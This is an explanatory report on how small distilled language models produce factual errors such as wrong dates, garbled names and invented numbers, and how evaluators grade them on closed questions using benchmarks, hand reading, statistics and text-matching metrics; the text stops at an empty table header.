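# Factual errors and invented details in small distilled language models: how they are detected and scored on closed questions

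## Distilled students, closed questions and the ways an answer can be wrong

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The largest models are expensive to run, so developers often use distillation to make a cheaper one. They train a small model, the student, to reproduce the text of a larger model, the teacher, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student can be much smaller than the teacher. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and students with as few as 77 million.

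Fluency tends to survive distillation into a smaller model better than factual accuracy does. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier research to note that a student can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Asked when a painter was born, such a student may give a complete, well-formed date with the wrong year. Evaluators look for these errors by asking the student short factual questions and comparing its answers with a key, which is the most difficult part.

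### How a student learns from its teacher

A single token is enough to show how the training methods differ. Suppose a model writes years in two-digit pieces and has got as far as "Mohammed Racim was born on June 24, 18". The right continuation is "96". Say the teacher gives "96" a probability of 80%, "69" a probability of 5%, and spreads 15% over everything else, while the student, before distillation, gives 25%, 60% and 15%. (These figures are made up for the illustration.)

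In the simplest method, sequence-level distillation, developers collect the teacher's replies to a large set of prompts and train the student to predict them token by token. If the teacher's reply contains "96" and the student gives "96" a probability of 25%, the student's loss at that point is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and training lowers the loss by raising that probability. The reply doesn't show how sure the teacher was. One time in twenty the teacher would have written "69", and training would then have pushed the student toward that year instead. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that the method needs only text from the teacher, so it works even where developers have no access to the teacher's probabilities.

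Where they do have that access, they can train the student on the probabilities directly. The loss is −Σ q(a) ln π(a), where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, π(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This loss is the sum of the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change, and the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. With the made-up figures, and counting "everything else" as one token, the divergence is about 0.81. It reaches zero only when the student also gives 80, 5 and 15, so the student learns the teacher's doubt about the year as well as the year itself. Developers often combine this with ordinary next-token training. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, for example, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) weight the divergence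 by α and the ordinary loss by 1 − α.

Both methods train the student to continue text that it did not write. In use, it continues its own text, and an early error can lead to a context its training never covered, where further errors are more likely. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token. A common score is the student's log-probability for the token minus the teacher's. If the student writes "69", the penalty is ln 0.60 − ln 0.05, about 2.48. If it writes "96", the score is −1.16, which encourages that answer. The average of this score over the student's own writing is the reverse KL divergence. Thinking Machines compares learning from teacher-written text to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves. The source of the text and the divergence can be chosen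 separately. Agarwal and colleagues also apply the forward divergence to student-written text, and their general method mixes student-written text with a fixed set of texts in any proportion.

Every method trains the student to match the teacher. No step compares the student's answer with a fact, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy the teacher's false dates. On-policy scores also depend on what the student has already written. In an example from Thinking Machines, a 4-billion-parameter student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the words that start the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text. A low penalty indicates only that the student agrees with the teacher, given the text so far. The choice of method also affects which facts the student learns.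 Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found that the reverse-KL version passes on reasoning skill but few new facts.

### What makes a question closed

A closed question has one short answer that a grader can check against a key. The entry in the key is called the reference answer, and it may list several accepted forms. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, ruled out asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. The question had to specify "which city" or "which company". The answer also could not change over time, so a question about a television character's partner has to name the season, since the partner may change in a later one.

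Other papers use "closed" in senses that conflict with the one used here. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, use "closed-book question answering" to mean that a model gets only the question and has to answer from its parameters. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the category "closed qa" includes requests for help with questions about a short story that the user supplies. The same paper puts "Who built the statue of liberty?" under "open qa", although it is clearly a closed question in this report's sense. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) uses "Closed QA" both for answering from supplied text and for picking from a list of options.

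This section mainly covers closed-book questions because they test what the student has kept in its parameters, though scores also depend on the model's size. When Roberts and colleagues trained T5 models of several sizes, without a teacher, to answer TriviaQA, a set of quiz-league questions, the 220-million-parameter model scored 29.1 on the test set and the 11-billion-parameter model scored 50.1. A student's wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that distillation caused the error, since a model that small might never have held the fact.

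Multiple-choice questions are less demanding than open-ended ones. A student that would wrongly write 1869 unprompted may still pick the correct date, 1896, from a list, and random guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. A model also can't garble a name that it only has to select. He et al. score the two formats separately, with open-ended recall in one group of tasks and multiple-choice knowledge in another.

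When a question comes with a passage, a true answer can still be an error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. They want evaluators to specify the "reference world", including what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give a starker example, in which a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model gives the real location, Paris, which is the wrong answer to that question. Closed-book questions avoid this conflict because the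 model is given no passage. Its answers are judged against facts about the world, and the answer key stands in for those facts.

### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Wei and colleagues grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. A response is not attempted if it doesn't give the full reference answer but contradicts nothing in it. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is graded incorrect, while "I don't know" is graded not attempted.

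The third grade matters because models differ greatly in how readily they guess. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of questions right and GPT-4o mini 8.6%, but Haiku answered 19.6% of the questions incorrectly and GPT-4o mini 90.5%. An evaluator who counted only right answers would miss this difference. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring also encourages guessing, since a guess sometimes earns a point and a blank never does.

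The line between "incorrect" and "not attempted" is less clear than the definitions suggest. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a corrected and reduced version of the benchmark, gives its grader worked examples about the names of Barack Obama's two daughters. "Malia" alone is graded incorrect, while a reply that names Malia as one daughter and expresses doubt about the other is graded not attempted. Both replies contain the same correct name, but only the second includes an acknowledgement that it is incomplete.

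### Kinds of wrong answer

Wrong answers to closed questions take a few recognizable forms. One is the invented number, a specific but false quantity or date that the model states as fact. It may be close to the truth, such as 11777 when the right ZIP code is 11779, or far from it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

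A garbled name, such as "Virgil Weghorst", is close to the right one in spelling or in its parts but isn't an accepted form of it. Other wrong answers name a real person or place, but not the correct one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. A reader without the answer key has no reason to doubt this answer, because Murakami is also a writer and his name is spelled correctly.

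A response can also give the right answer and add a false detail. For example, it could correctly name Weghorst but put one of his goals in the 38th minute, when he scored in the 83rd and again in stoppage time. The three grades mostly don't reflect this kind of error. Haas and colleagues tell their grader to judge only the direct answer and ignore any extra information that does not contradict the reference. One response they print correctly names Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam and gives 27 May 1950 as the date he left office, a year later than the date in the question. They list it among correct answers that add information or correct an assumption, and do not say whether its date is right.

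Some errors fit none of these categories. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", which is wrong but is neither a number nor a name. The answer also included an invented year, 2005, for a dissertation from 2001.

People call all of these errors hallucinations, but they define the word differently. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, a special case of error, and everything above qualifies. Liu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world, which includes a right answer with a false detail. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses "closed" in yet another sense. It defines a closed-domain hallucination as made-up information that was not in a supplied context, and an open-domain hallucination as a confident falsehood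 about the world without reference to any particular input. Under these definitions, a wrong answer to a closed-book question is an open-domain hallucination.

Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treat factual error as a separate problem. On their account, a model with training data up to 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but does not hallucinate. Oddly, a distilled student that faithfully repeats a false date from its teacher's training text does not hallucinate in this sense either, because its answer is consistent with its training data. An evaluator with only the question, the answer and the key can tell that the date is false, but not whether the student repeated it or made it up, so only the broader use of the word is workable for scoring.

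### Five running examples

The questions and reference answers below come from SimpleQA Verified, with the wording of the questions slightly shortened.

| | Question | Reference answer | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On what day, month and year did the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's life begin? | June 24, 1896 | June 24, 1869 |
| B | How many games did Matija Radović play for Hofstra in 2017–18? | 25 | 125 |
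| C | What exact number of people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018? | 2,111,578 | 2,111,532 |
| D | Who was governor of Assam from February to May 1949? | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakash |
| E | Which university gave David Hibbett his Bachelor of Arts degree? | University of Massachusetts Amherst | UMass Amherst |

The answer in C is a real one that Haas and colleagues report from a model they do not name or describe as a student. The other four student answers are constructed.

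Example A reverses the last two digits of the year. Example B adds a digit in front of the correct number, giving more games than any college basketball team plays in a season. Example C is off by only 46 visitors in more than two million, about 0.002%, but the question asks for the exact number, and the full response attributes its figure to official statistics from an association of visitor attractions. How much credit C gets for being close depends on the grading rule.

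Grading D requires a decision about spelling. "Prakasa" and "Prakash" differ by one letter and are two ways of writing the same Indian name in Roman script, but the names of two different people sometimes differ by only one letter too. Haas and colleagues tell their grader to forgive typos when it is clearly the same name, and would accept "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung", but someone still has to decide when a name is clearly the same.

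E is correct. "UMass Amherst" is the everyday short form of the university's name, and a grader that doesn't recognize it will wrongly mark the answer as an error.

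## Reading the student's answers by hand, case by case

The simplest way to study a student's errors is to read its answers alongside the answer key. To find where an error came from, the reader also needs the teacher's answer to the same question and the student's own answer from before distillation.

### Four columns

The evaluator gives each question, with the same wording and settings, to the teacher and to the student before and after distillation, then places the three answers next to the reference. The table does this for the five running examples. Its "after" column repeats the student answers from the earlier table. The teacher's answers and the "before" answers are made up for this table.

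| | Reference | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 24, 1896 | June 24, 1869 | March 2, 1901 | June 24, 1869 | Error copied from the teacher |
| B | 25 | 25 | 125 | 125 | Error the student already made |
| C | 2,111,578 | 2,111,578 | I don't know | 2,111,532 | New guess in place of a blank |
| D | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakash | Error introduced by distillation |
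| E | University of Massachusetts Amherst | UMass Amherst | UMass Amherst | UMass Amherst | Reference too narrow |

In A, the student started with its own wrong date and ended up with the teacher's. Two models can make the same mistake independently, for instance by learning from the same faulty web page, but this is less likely with an odd slip like swapped digits in a year than with a popular misconception. The training data can often show whether the student copied the error. In sequence-level distillation, the developers have the teacher's replies as text, and a reply that puts Racim's birth in 1869 would be strong evidence of copying. On-policy distillation leaves no such text because the teacher only scores what the student writes, so the evaluator would have to check how much probability the teacher gives to "69".

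Distillation neither caused nor corrected the error in B. In C, the student declined to answer before distillation and gave an invented number afterwards, so no correct answer was lost. D is the only case where a correct answer became wrong after distillation, and only if the reader counts the spelling as an error.

In case E, all three answers agree but differ from the key, so the reader should consult an outside source. Here the key lacks a common short form of the answer. The same pattern would appear if the key were wrong or if the teacher and student shared an error, so agreement among the models is a reason to check the key but not to overrule it.

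Under the usual scoring, with E accepted, the student went from two right answers out of five to one. Of the four errors after distillation, one came from the teacher, one predates distillation, one is a guess where the student had previously left a blank, and one is a misspelling. The two scores fairly summarize how often the student is right, but an evaluator who saw only them might wrongly conclude that distillation had erased a fact.

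Some rows remain ambiguous. If the student had already answered 1869 before distillation, the table doesn't show whether it kept its own error or relearned it from the teacher. The choice of "before" model also matters. A model fresh from pretraining may not answer questions in a usable form, and any further training can change its answers, with or without a teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, therefore compare each distilled student with a copy of the same model fine-tuned without a teacher, which makes differences between the two easier to attribute to the teacher. The experiments on factual recall described later use the same kind of control.

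### 37 for 33

Ramesh and colleagues also print three pairs of teacher and student answers that show what a reader can find in a single error. The questions are arithmetic word problems, so they test reasoning rather than recall. In one, Randy has 37 blocks and builds a tower from 33 and a house from 13, and the question is how many more blocks went into the tower than the house. The teacher subtracts 13 from 33 and gets 20. The student also plans to subtract the house blocks from the tower blocks, but writes 37 − 13 = 24.

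This is scored as one wrong answer, the same as nonsense would be. Ramesh and colleagues consider the student's steps valid apart from the substituted number. That may be slightly generous, since 37 is in the question as a distraction and most of the difficulty is picking the right quantity. Still, the student stated the right plan, and a reader can see exactly where it went wrong.

Ramesh and colleagues measure how closely a student's reasoning follows its teacher's with a "fidelity" score, based on the overlap between the words of the two texts. The answer with 37 in it scored 0.77. In another problem, the student correctly decided to multiply 28 by 4 but wrote 56 instead of 112, and scored 0.79. The only correct answer of the three had the lowest score, 0.13. Both models subtracted 185 from 310, but only the teacher first set the problem up as an equation. They call the two lines of reasoning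 entirely different, but the two look like much the same subtraction in different words, which suggests that the fidelity score partly measures wording.

The same thing can happen with facts. "Mohammed Racim was born on June 24, 1869" differs from the correct sentence by only one word, the one the question is about.

Agreement with the teacher on final answers is a better measure than overlap in wording, but it doesn't measure accuracy either, because a student that agrees with a wrong answer is also wrong. Suppose a teacher gets 80 of 100 questions right. A student that copies every answer agrees with the teacher on all 100 and also scores 80. Another student that matches the 80 correct answers and gets 5 of the other 20 right scores 85, but it can agree with the teacher on at most 95.

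Ramesh and colleagues calculated rank correlations across their teacher–student pairs on six sets of math problems. The correlations between fidelity and student performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none of the six was statistically significant. The correlations between agreement on final answers and student performance were negative on all six sets, and the strongest was −0.63, on MultiArith.

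In that last figure, the paper labels the quantity "student performance", but the term probably means the improvement from distillation, as it does in the paper's analysis of model size. On MultiArith the fine-tuned teachers get more than 92% of the problems right, so a student with high raw accuracy would almost have to agree with them. If the figure does refer to improvement, it may mean only that students already close to their teacher had little left to gain. The printed examples show that a student can follow its teacher closely and still be wrong, but the correlations are weaker evidence of how often this happens.

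### Case studies in distillation papers

Many papers that propose a new distillation method print a few sample answers next to their scores. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), who modify the reverse KL objective to make students less overconfident, present five case studies in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*. Each gives an instruction, the reference, and the outputs of ten students, each trained with a different objective. The tables omit the teacher's answer and the student's answer before distillation.

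One case asks for the proper nouns in a short passage about Toby, Mr. Krebs and Mrs. Dvorak. Two of the students garble the names. One lists all three correctly, then continues with a story in which Krebs becomes "Krabs". The other turns Dvorak into "Dvorac", "Dvorack" and "Dvoraken", and adds a Mr. Bacon and a Mr. Schmidt who aren't in the passage. Both students had the correct spelling in the prompt and had already reproduced it once, so a garbled name doesn't have to come from a missing fact. Without columns for the teacher and the undistilled student, a reader can't tell whether they make the same errors. The students also wrote at a temperature of 1, which leaves a good deal of chance in the choice of each token, so a second run might have gone differently.

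In another case, the reference answer is doubtful. The task is to write a question about a passage that lists the capitals of California, Florida and Texas. The reference answer is a question about the capital of the United States, which the passage doesn't mention. The student trained with the new objective produces that question word for word, and Luong and colleagues count this as a success.

The paper's scores show that the five cases are not typical of the student's output. Four of them come from one test set and one student with 1.3 billion parameters. In three of those four, the student trained with the new objective reproduces the reference exactly. Its average ROUGE-L score on that test set is 29.84. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference, and an exact match scores 100, so the average would be at least 75 if three in four answers were exact matches.

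A few chosen examples can show that a kind of error exists, which refutes any claim that it never happens. They also help a reader understand what a score counts and suggest what to look for in a larger sample. They can't show how common the error is or which method produces fewer such errors, so the comparison between methods in the Luong paper has to rest on the benchmark averages.

### Fluent answers and plausible numbers

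Students inherit their teachers' style, which can influence the people who judge the students' answers. The best-known evidence comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on text from ChatGPT, mostly conversations users had posted online. This was sequence-level distillation, although they call it imitation because they could access the proprietary teacher only through its outputs.

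About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The results were very different on Natural Questions, a set of closed questions drawn from Google searches.

| Training data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
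| None (before distillation) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar short questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 31. The larger student got about half as many of these questions right, and fewer than it had before distillation, even though raters often couldn't tell it from ChatGPT in quality.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the gap to style. GPT-4 rated 57% of the model's outputs as authoritative in tone before distillation and 98% or 99% afterwards, in line with ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the undistilled model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%. The researchers argue that workers without expertise or much time can miss errors in answers that sound this confident.

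The two results measure somewhat different things, however. The workers gave an overall preference on open-ended prompts, and nobody asked them to check each fact against a key. The closed-book scores required an exact textual match, which may penalize a student that has learned to answer in full sentences. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the format of the benchmarks. Some of the drop from 17 to 10 could therefore come from a change in how the student phrases its answers, and reading the lost answers one by one would show how much.

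Later that year, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the style effect more directly. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and crowd workers marked the errors they saw. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully labeled 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The answers were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. Even so, the experiment supports the explanation that Gudibande and colleagues gave.

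The 2023 study's broader conclusion has held up less well. A revised version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), softens the flat statement that imitation is a false promise to the claim that it can teach models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output but falls short in many other ways. The revision also adds a test on news summaries, where the same broad training that lowered the closed-book scores raised the smaller model's score from 22.1 to 28.7. The table above shows students improving on closed questions when the training data resembles those questions, and Ramesh and colleagues likewise found gains for small students on math and commonsense tasks. The 2023 study's models are long out of date, but its warning about raters still stands, as does its example of broad distillation lowering a closed-book score.

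A reader with an answer key is better protected than those crowd workers, because they can see that 1869 is not 1896 without relying on the student's tone. But the key helps only with the facts it contains. If a student correctly names Sri Prakasa and adds the date on which he left office, the reader can't check the date against the key, and a specific date looks equally plausible whether it's right or wrong. The visitor count in example C would be just as hard to judge without its reference.

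The only way to catch such errors is to look them up. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), annotators first compared each answer with the reference and could consult outside sources when that didn't settle a specific claim. They counted a false detail as a hallucination even when the main answer was correct. An answer that names the right governor but the wrong date would therefore count as a hallucination, whereas the SimpleQA Verified grader would ignore the date. Both rules are defensible, but they lead to different error rates for the same student, so an evaluator has to say which one applies.

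Raters often disagree about facts, probably in part because looking things up is slow. Hosking and colleagues measured how consistently their workers marked ten types of error. Agreement was 0.94 (1 is perfect) on whether a response was a refusal, but 0.64, the lowest of the ten, on whether it contained a factual error.

### How many answers to read

Careful reading takes time, so samples tend to be small. Suppose an evaluator reads 20 answers picked at random and finds no errors. If the student's true error rate were 14%, the chance of getting all 20 right would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of up to about 14% is still compatible with the clean sample at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 1%, the evaluator would have to read 299 answers without finding an error.

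A small sample gives an imprecise error rate even when it contains some errors. Five errors in 20 answers is a rate of 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. With 75 errors in 300 answers, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to roughly 20% to 30%.

A student tested before and after distillation answers the same questions both times, so its results can be compared question by question. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, it gets 60 right both times and 28 wrong both times, loses 9 that it used to get right, and gains 3 that it used to get wrong. Its score falls from 69 to 63. The evidence on whether this fall is real comes from how the 12 changed results divide between losses and gains, since the 88 unchanged results don't help to decide.

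If distillation had no overall effect, each of those 12 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 2¹², or about 0.15. This is the p-value of the exact McNemar test, which Valjakka and colleagues use on two versions of a grading prompt, applied to the same answers, to check whether one version fixes more cases than it breaks. A p-value of 0.15 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it doesn't rule out chance, but it doesn't show that distillation was harmless either. With three times as many questions and the same proportions, 27 lost and 9 gained, the p-value would be about 0.004.

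### Reading only the losses

An evaluator who reads only the questions that a student answered correctly before distillation and incorrectly afterwards will find real errors, but their number is a misleading measure of what distillation did to the student.

Two identical models that answer at random, with a 50% chance of being right on each question, will each get about 50 out of 100 questions right. The second will get wrong about half of the questions the first got right, and will get right about half of the others. Someone who reads only the first model's correct answers will find that half of them have been "lost" in the second, although the two models are equally accurate.

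A student model's answers are somewhat random on facts it has only partly learned. The made-up student from the start of the report gave "96" a probability of 25%, so if it samples its answers, it gets Racim's birth year right one time in four. An evaluator who sees a correct answer on one run has a 75% chance of seeing a wrong one on the next, which can look like forgetting even though there was no training in between.

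On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Ramesh and colleagues compared a student of half a billion parameters with a copy trained without a teacher. The two gave the same final answer on only 21% of the problems, though distillation raised accuracy by no more than about 12 percentage points. Both models got most of the problems wrong, so many of the differences could be between one wrong answer and another. The researchers' settings also suggest that they sampled at a temperature of 1, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

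One safeguard is to read the gains along with the losses, which the McNemar test requires anyway. Another is to run the undistilled student twice and count the right answers it loses between runs. Only losses beyond that number can count against distillation.

Selection can also happen before the student answers any questions. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in detecting hallucinations in Arabic. One of the contest's two sources is a set of 827 questions whose makers kept only questions that consistently led models to hallucinate. This is a sensible way to collect errors for a detector to find, but error rates will be higher on these questions than on ordinary ones, so a student's losses on them would be hard to interpret.

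### Setting up a fair reading

Most of these problems have known remedies, which have to be in place before the reading starts. The evaluator should sample questions at random and include all the answers to each one. Valjakka and colleagues did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, drawing 300 questions at random from three question sets and keeping all three models' answers to each, for 900 answers in total. An evaluator who mainly wants to study errors can read more of the questions on which the answers changed, as long as the final figures weight each group by its true size.

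The readers shouldn't know which answer came from which model. Someone who expects distillation to do damage may grade the "after" column more strictly, and someone who can see that the teacher gave the same answer may be more lenient. It makes sense to shuffle the answers, grade each one separately against the reference, and only then put them back into columns. Blinding doesn't remove the influence of style. The crowd workers in the Gudibande study were also blind, but they could still see the student's confident tone. One option is to cut the bare answer out of its sentence and grade it first, then check the rest of the text for false details.

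Grading separately also helps because a bad overall impression seems to affect the judgment of each part. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several worked examples and trained, knowledgeable annotators would reduce this effect.

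At least two people should grade some of the same answers independently, to show how much the result depends on the grader. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the Valjakka study, one annotator labeled all 900 answers and a second labeled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Alansari and colleagues describe a larger hand-labeling effort, in which people marked 17 models' 14,059 answers to the 827 Arabic questions as hallucinated or not. Labels like these are also used to test automatic graders, but any disagreement between the humans limits what the test can show.

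Readers agree less about the type of error than about whether an answer is correct. In an audit of 120 answers for *HIVE* (2026), a hallucination-detection method, two annotators agreed on correctness 94% of the time and on the type of hallucination 83% of the time. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are closer (0.88 and 0.80) because chance agreement is rarer with more categories. Sorting errors into "copied", "old" and "introduced" is partly mechanical once the answers are graded, but counts of garbled names or invented numbers are somewhat less reliable than counts of wrong answers.

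It also helps to screen the readers and to plan for disagreement. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), the researchers asked candidates to rate how certain each of 15 trial outputs sounded. They kept the most accurate candidates and took the majority vote of three readers. They left out the outputs with no majority, about 5% of the total. For factual questions, it would be better to look those cases up, since they may well be the difficult ones.

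The rules for scoring names and numbers have to be written before anyone sees the answers. They should settle, for example, whether a count has to be exact, whether a date with the right year but the wrong day counts as an error, which short forms are acceptable, and when a different spelling still counts as the same name. They should also cover hedged answers.

Small decisions of this kind can change the result. Suppose two of the nine lost answers in the earlier example are like "Sri Prakash", a different spelling of the right name. If the rule accepts them, the student has lost 7 answers and gained 3, its score falls by 4 points instead of 6, and the p-value rises from 0.15 to 0.34. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the columns can therefore influence how large a drop the evaluation shows.

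## Matching the answer's text against the reference

A program can apply a written scoring rule consistently to thousands of answers in seconds. The simplest programs compare the words or characters of the student's answer with those of the reference and ignore the question. Their accuracy varies widely with the kind of answer and is lowest for the numbers and names that students tend to get wrong.

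### Normalization and exact match

Many text-matching rules come from SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage that the model can see. The official scoring script, hosted on Hugging Face, first normalizes the model's answer and the reference by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation, removing the words "a", "an" and "the", and reducing each run of spaces to one, in that order. For example, "June 24, 1896." becomes "june 24 1896". The exact match score is 1 if the normalized strings are identical and 0 if they aren't. When there are several accepted answers, the script compares the model's answer with each one and keeps the highest score.

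All five running examples score 0. This score is correct for the false date in A and the invented numbers in B and C, but wrong for "UMass Amherst" in E. Whether it is correct for "Sri Prakash" in D depends on how the evaluator has decided to treat spellings.

People sometimes fail exact match too. In *SQuAD* (2016), the researchers scored one person's answer to each question against other people's answers, and 77.0% matched. Most mismatches came from optional words, as in "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough", and few came from real disagreement.

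Exact match also has no equivalent of "not attempted". In example C, the student's answer changed from "I don't know" to an invented number, and both answers scored 0. An evaluator can search for phrases that signal a refusal, but the list has to include the phrases the model uses. NVIDIA's *Scoring*, the documentation for an evaluation toolkit, gives "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" as the signs of a refusal, so a search for those two phrases would miss "I don't know".

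### Credit for shared words

Token F1 gives partial credit for words in common. (A token here is a whole word left after normalization, unlike the word pieces that a language model writes.) Precision, P, is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

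In A, the date is wrong, but the answer and the reference have three words each and share two, "june" and "24". Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. In E, "umass amherst" is the correct university but shares only one of its two words with the four-word reference, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.33, half the score of the false date.

Changing the F1 threshold doesn't help. "Monsoon trough" scored against "movement of the monsoon trough" also gets 0.67, the same as the false date, so any threshold that accepts one accepts the other. Huang (2022) makes the general point in *'Tis but Thy Name* that F1 doesn't track correctness well at any threshold.

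ROUGE-L, developed for evaluating summaries, takes word order into account. Instead of counting shared words, it uses the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It gives the same scores as token F1 on the running examples, but the two differ on "24 June 1896", a correct answer to A. Token F1 ignores order and gives this answer 1.00, while ROUGE-L gives it 0.67, no more than it gives the false date.

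Both measures penalize long answers. If the reference is one word and a correct answer has n words, the precision is 1/n, the recall is 1, and the score is 2/(n + 1). *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers label hallucinations, examines the common practice of counting an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score reaches 0.3. At that threshold, a sentence giving the correct year fails if it is longer than five words. In the study's example, a twelve-word sentence giving 1813 as the year *Pride and Prejudice* came out scores 0.15. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes with a score of 0.50 against a reference of "24 episodes".

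This can distort a comparison between two versions of a student, because training often changes how long the answers are. The same study tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on Natural Questions. When told only to be brief, the model scored 7.8% under ROUGE-L and 39.0% when graded by GPT-4o mini. After the researchers added five sample questions with short answers to the prompt, the ROUGE-L score rose to 20.9%, while the GPT-4o mini score fell slightly to 35.8%. Someone who saw only the ROUGE-L scores would think the model had become much more accurate. Distillation on chatty text could have the opposite effect, as it may have done in the Gudibande study.

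Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) that text matching already rejected correct answers that were missing from the answer key, and that large language models made this problem worse because their answers are longer.

### Containment

The usual fix for long answers is a containment test, which checks whether the normalized reference appears anywhere in the normalized answer. The sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* passes this test. In the NVIDIA toolkit, the test is named "fuzzy match", although it does not allow for misspellings.

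Substring matching accepts example B because "125" contains "25". Requiring whole words fixes that case, but it would still accept "He played 33 games and started 25", where 25 is the answer to a different question. Substring matching also accepts any false detail that comes with the right answer. "Sri Prakasa, who left office in 1962" would pass even if the year were wrong, whereas exact match rejects the whole sentence.

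### Counting changed characters

Edit distance works on characters instead of words. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer string

Turning "june 24 1869" into "june 24 1896" takes two substitutions in 12 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. "Sri Prakash" and "Sri Prakasa" differ by one character in 11, so their similarity is 0.91. Turning "UMass Amherst" into "University of Massachusetts Amherst" takes 22 insertions, which gives a similarity of 0.37.

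| | Student's answer | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Containment | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
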